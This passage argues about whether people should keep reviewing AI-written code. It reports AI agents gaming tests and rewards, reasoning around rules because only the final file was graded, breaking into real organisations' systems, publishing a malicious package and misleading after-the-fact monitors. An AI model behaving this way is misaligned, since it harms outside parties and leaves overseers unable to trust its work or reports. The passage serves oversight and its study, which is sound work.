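Some teams know they are falling behind and carry on. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." When the code later broke, some of these teams gave it back to an agent because nobody could work out what was wrong. Other teams may not notice the loss. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), it can stay hidden as long as tests pass and new features keep arriving. Reviewers will find it only if they ask about the reasoning and assumptions behind the code as well as what the code does.

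Reviewers who stop reading changes may also find it hard to regain their understanding of the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' published views, proposes that shallow review leaves people less able to review the same code later. The paper does not measure how strong this effect is, but the effect is plausible, since a reviewer who skipped the last ten changes to a payment system will find the eleventh harder to judge.

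Asking an agent to explain the code is a good substitute for knowing what each function does, but someone has to think of the right question, and the reason for a choice may not be written down anywhere. Design meetings teach people the plan but don't show whether the agent followed it.

A team could directly check how well it understands its code. Twice a year, the theatre could plant a fault in a practice copy of the payment system and ask an engineer to find it without an agent. If that takes two days instead of two hours, it would suggest a loss of understanding that tests and bug reports would not have shown.

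### Doing what was asked and missing the point

Suppose the theatre's manager asks an agent to reduce complaints about double charges. The agent moves the complaints form to a page that few customers find, and complaints fall by half. The code works and every test passes, but a person reading the change would probably object.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, reports milder examples from training. The company used models to search for episodes in which Claude recognised a rule and then argued its way around it, and these models flagged about 2% of the episodes from late in the training of Claude Mythos 5. In 42% of the episodes flagged for Mythos 5, Claude reasoned roughly that the tests wouldn't check. In one, it noted that force-quitting a program would break its instructions, but did it anyway because only the final file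 would be graded.

Someone who read only the final file would have missed the force-quit. Such shortcuts may be more or less common in customers' work than in training.

The best substitute for reading the changes is for the person who asked for the work to try it and compare it with what they wanted. They don't need to read code to notice that a complaints form has moved. But they will miss anything they don't think to try, and a short trial won't reveal that the agent has stored customers' card numbers insecurely.

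Reviewers already seem to be spending more of their effort on the purpose and design of changes. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% said they work harder than before to verify that a change addresses the right problem, and 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent. Some interviewees credited AI tools with removing small mistakes before human review.

### Feedback for the next model

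When a reviewer corrects an agent, the correction shows what the agent got wrong, and a company can use it to train a later model. If people approve changes without reading them, they label any bad work in them as good. Reverts and failed tests correct some of these labels, but reverts come late, and neither catches a problem that nobody has noticed.

Approving a change without reading it is worse than recording no approval, because a company can leave unreviewed changes out of its training data but can't tell which approvals came from someone who hadn't read the change. A team that lets changes through unread should at least record them as unread.

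Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which a similar kind of checking fell behind. A reinforcement learning environment combines a task with a way of scoring it. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones for people to judge, but people wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month, and during that time it flagged more than 10% of those in use.

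To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat. In simulations, the model would attack other systems and tamper with its own reward to get a high score. Ordinary training contains a much smaller share of flawed environments, so the experiment shows that harm is possible, but not how large it usually is. Still, a flawed environment can affect far more people than a careless approval on the theatre's website, because millions may use the model trained on it.

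People's honest preferences can also be poor feedback. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early environments meant to teach it to respect boundaries. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two, so the company released the more usable version. It now considers that decision a mistake. Employees could judge how pleasant the model was to work with, but ordinary use gave them little chance to see how it would behave when given an impossible task.

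### The dispute over keeping human review

Organisations have reached opposite conclusions about human review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They contrast this with guidelines from the Debian operating system project and the security organisation OWASP, which require a person to review every change. Respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected to spend at least as much time on review in future as they did then.

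In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Rachel Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that teams have been using review to solve the wrong problems. She thinks a finished change is a bad place to discuss whether someone built the right thing, so a team should compare designs before building one. She also argues that junior engineers learn more by working beside an experienced colleague than by reading the colleague's finished code, and that machines can check formatting and known security problems. Laycock writes that "we need engineers to understand systems, not diffs," and would have people review only exceptional changes, such as those that cross a sensitive security boundary or that the team isn't confident about.

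Reviewing only exceptional changes depends on people knowing which changes are exceptional. In the experiment with planted defects, people who missed one were usually confident in their answer, so a rule that sends only doubtful changes to a reviewer would have let most of those defects through. A meeting before the work starts can't cover problems that appear only once the code exists.

Teams may also drop review without replacing it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, more developers agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss designs with them less in advance. Interviewees explained that AI makes prototypes so quick to build that people try a design first and discuss it afterwards. Laycock's proposal would require them to reverse that habit.

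Houck, who works with the software measurement company DX, wants to automate routine checks and save people's attention for changes that need judgement. In Houck's earlier research, developers welcomed AI that flags risky changes but did not want it to merge code or take final accountability. Houck's main warning is that a company may automate review because machines find bugs well, then discover that it has also removed the way its engineers learned the system. Even Meta's RADAR team acknowledges that knowledge transfer could suffer.

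Finding time to read the changes is difficult. Houck reports that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their working time on review, which is just under three hours of a 40-hour week. At 200 lines an hour, that is enough time to review 560 lines. The typical developer in Newman and colleagues' survey already spends six to ten hours a week on review. A person who has ninety seconds for each change won't learn much about the system or teach anyone else, so requiring a person to approve every change doesn't preserve the benefits Houck describes. Laycock shares the worry about lost understanding but considers mandatory pull requests a weak defence against it.

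*Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026) starts from the rule "I will not read a line of this code". Martin writes the requirements and has agents turn them into tests. Automated rules block common faults in AI-written code, such as duplication and fake tests. Several different models then review the change. One sees only the edits, one the whole project and one only the specification. Finally, Martin tries the software as a customer would.

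Martin's best argument is that human review never guaranteed working software either. Each further reading found a few more bugs, so teams always had to decide how many readings were worth paying for, and models have made each reading very cheap. Martin also admits that it isn't safe to stop reading code, and that review was how people learned the system and saw what their colleagues were building.

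But all of Martin's checks depend on the requirements, and Martin says that keeping them accurate at this speed is still unsolved. If the requirements omit the case of a customer who buys tickets for two shows, code that blocks the second purchase can pass every later check, whereas someone who read the code might question the one-minute rule.

Martin's and Laycock's approaches make most sense where a mistake does little harm. Martin's example is a service that reports football scores, and one drawback Martin accepts is a little more downtime. The owner of a payment system has more to lose. Laycock is probably right that earlier conversations help design and teaching more than comments on finished code do, but the evidence so far is mostly argument and experience. A company could test this by having some teams read every change and others spend the same hours on pairing and design, then giving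 them all the same fault to repair after six months.

### What a revert can't undo

A revert doesn't undo what the new code did while it was running:

**total harm = harm done at once + harm per day × days until someone stops it**

Monitoring and quick reverts only shorten the time a faulty change stays live. Suppose a bug makes a theatre overcharge 20 customers a day by £45 each. If the theatre notices after two days, it owes £1,800, and if it notices after thirty, it owes £27,000. Either way, it can refund the money. But if a change exposes 50,000 customers' card numbers and somebody copies them, reverting the change an hour later won't get them back.

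Some harm can be reversed only if someone notices it. For example, if a theatre refunds season-ticket holders slightly too little for a year, it can pay them the difference only after someone discovers the mistake.

A team can leave more changes unread when it can find and repair the damage later. Otherwise, a person, a classifier or a limit on what the agent can reach has to prevent the harm. This applies especially to the commands an agent runs, which can do damage before there is a finished change to review.

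### When people learned what the models had done

In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been asked to break into fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. These were not ordinary coding tasks, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic gives its customers. The case is still useful because the models worked for many hours, taking up to thousands of actions, while nobody read what they were doing.

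According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest of the first three incidents happened in April. The company began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found all three by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

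That search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some others that had internet access. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

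Much of the harm was immediate. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed it in less than an hour, and few software teams could revert a bad change faster. But by then 15 real systems had run the package, and the model had used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

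Reading the January record soon afterwards might have prevented the later incidents, though it would not have helped the person whose information the model had already read. The same partner built the tests in all four incidents, so someone who had noticed the open connection in January could have had it closed before April. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran and reviewing the records more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It had generally run only automated reviews of a sample of records after the tests ended.

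Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, though the company built these monitors after it knew what to look for. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic believes the classifier would have stopped the harm in the first two cases.

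A monitor that reads records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated, and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the research model's case only because that model had written about the harm it had done, which was hard to see from its actions alone.

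People can be misled in the same way. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In September, after a closer analysis, it judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. If people had read the models' work earlier, they would therefore probably have found that the models had reached the internet, but they might not have learned why the models carried on.

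OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI uncovered the full activity only after an alert on 19 July. By then, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Review could have changed the outcome only if the first team's observations had reached people who understood them and could stop the tests.

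Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. For harm that can't be undone, limiting what an agent can reach is a better first defence than reviewing what it did. But somebody has to check that the limit works, since everyone involved believed these systems were cut off.

### Who answers for an approval

Review also makes a particular person answerable for a change. Agents may already be weakening that accountability. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 31% agreed that authors now take criticism of their code less personally, and 12% disagreed. That makes reviews friendlier, but one explanation from the interviews is that people feel less ownership of code an AI wrote.

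A company can name an owner for each part of its software, keep a log of approvals and make owners deal with failures at night. These measures give the owner a reason to care about the code, but they don't ensure that the owner understands it.

Someone who approves a change they couldn't have understood is at most accepting the risk, given the tests. They can't honestly claim to have checked that the change is right. Accepting the risk can be reasonable, as when a manager relies on a specialist, but approvers need to know whether they are being asked to check a change or to accept its risk. A team could record the two kinds of approval separately.

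Responsibility should also depend on how much control each person had. If the theatre's engineer approves a faulty payment change after skipping the tests, much of the blame is the engineer's. If the manager sent over six large changes at lunchtime and insisted on a release at three o'clock, the manager made careful review impossible and bears more of the blame. Blaming whoever clicked "approve" would hide the cause and leave the next engineer in the same position. Anthropic, by contrast, said it would approach the fixes after its July incidents as if it alone were responsible, although an outside partner had built the tests.

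The European Union's AI Act reflects a similar view of what oversight requires. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so it wouldn't normally cover an agent that edits a ticketing website. The makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

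These duties concern how people supervise a system in use, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read each change to the system's code. But an employer couldn't satisfy the duties by having someone approve the software's rejections of job applicants if that person had no way to tell when a rejection was wrong.
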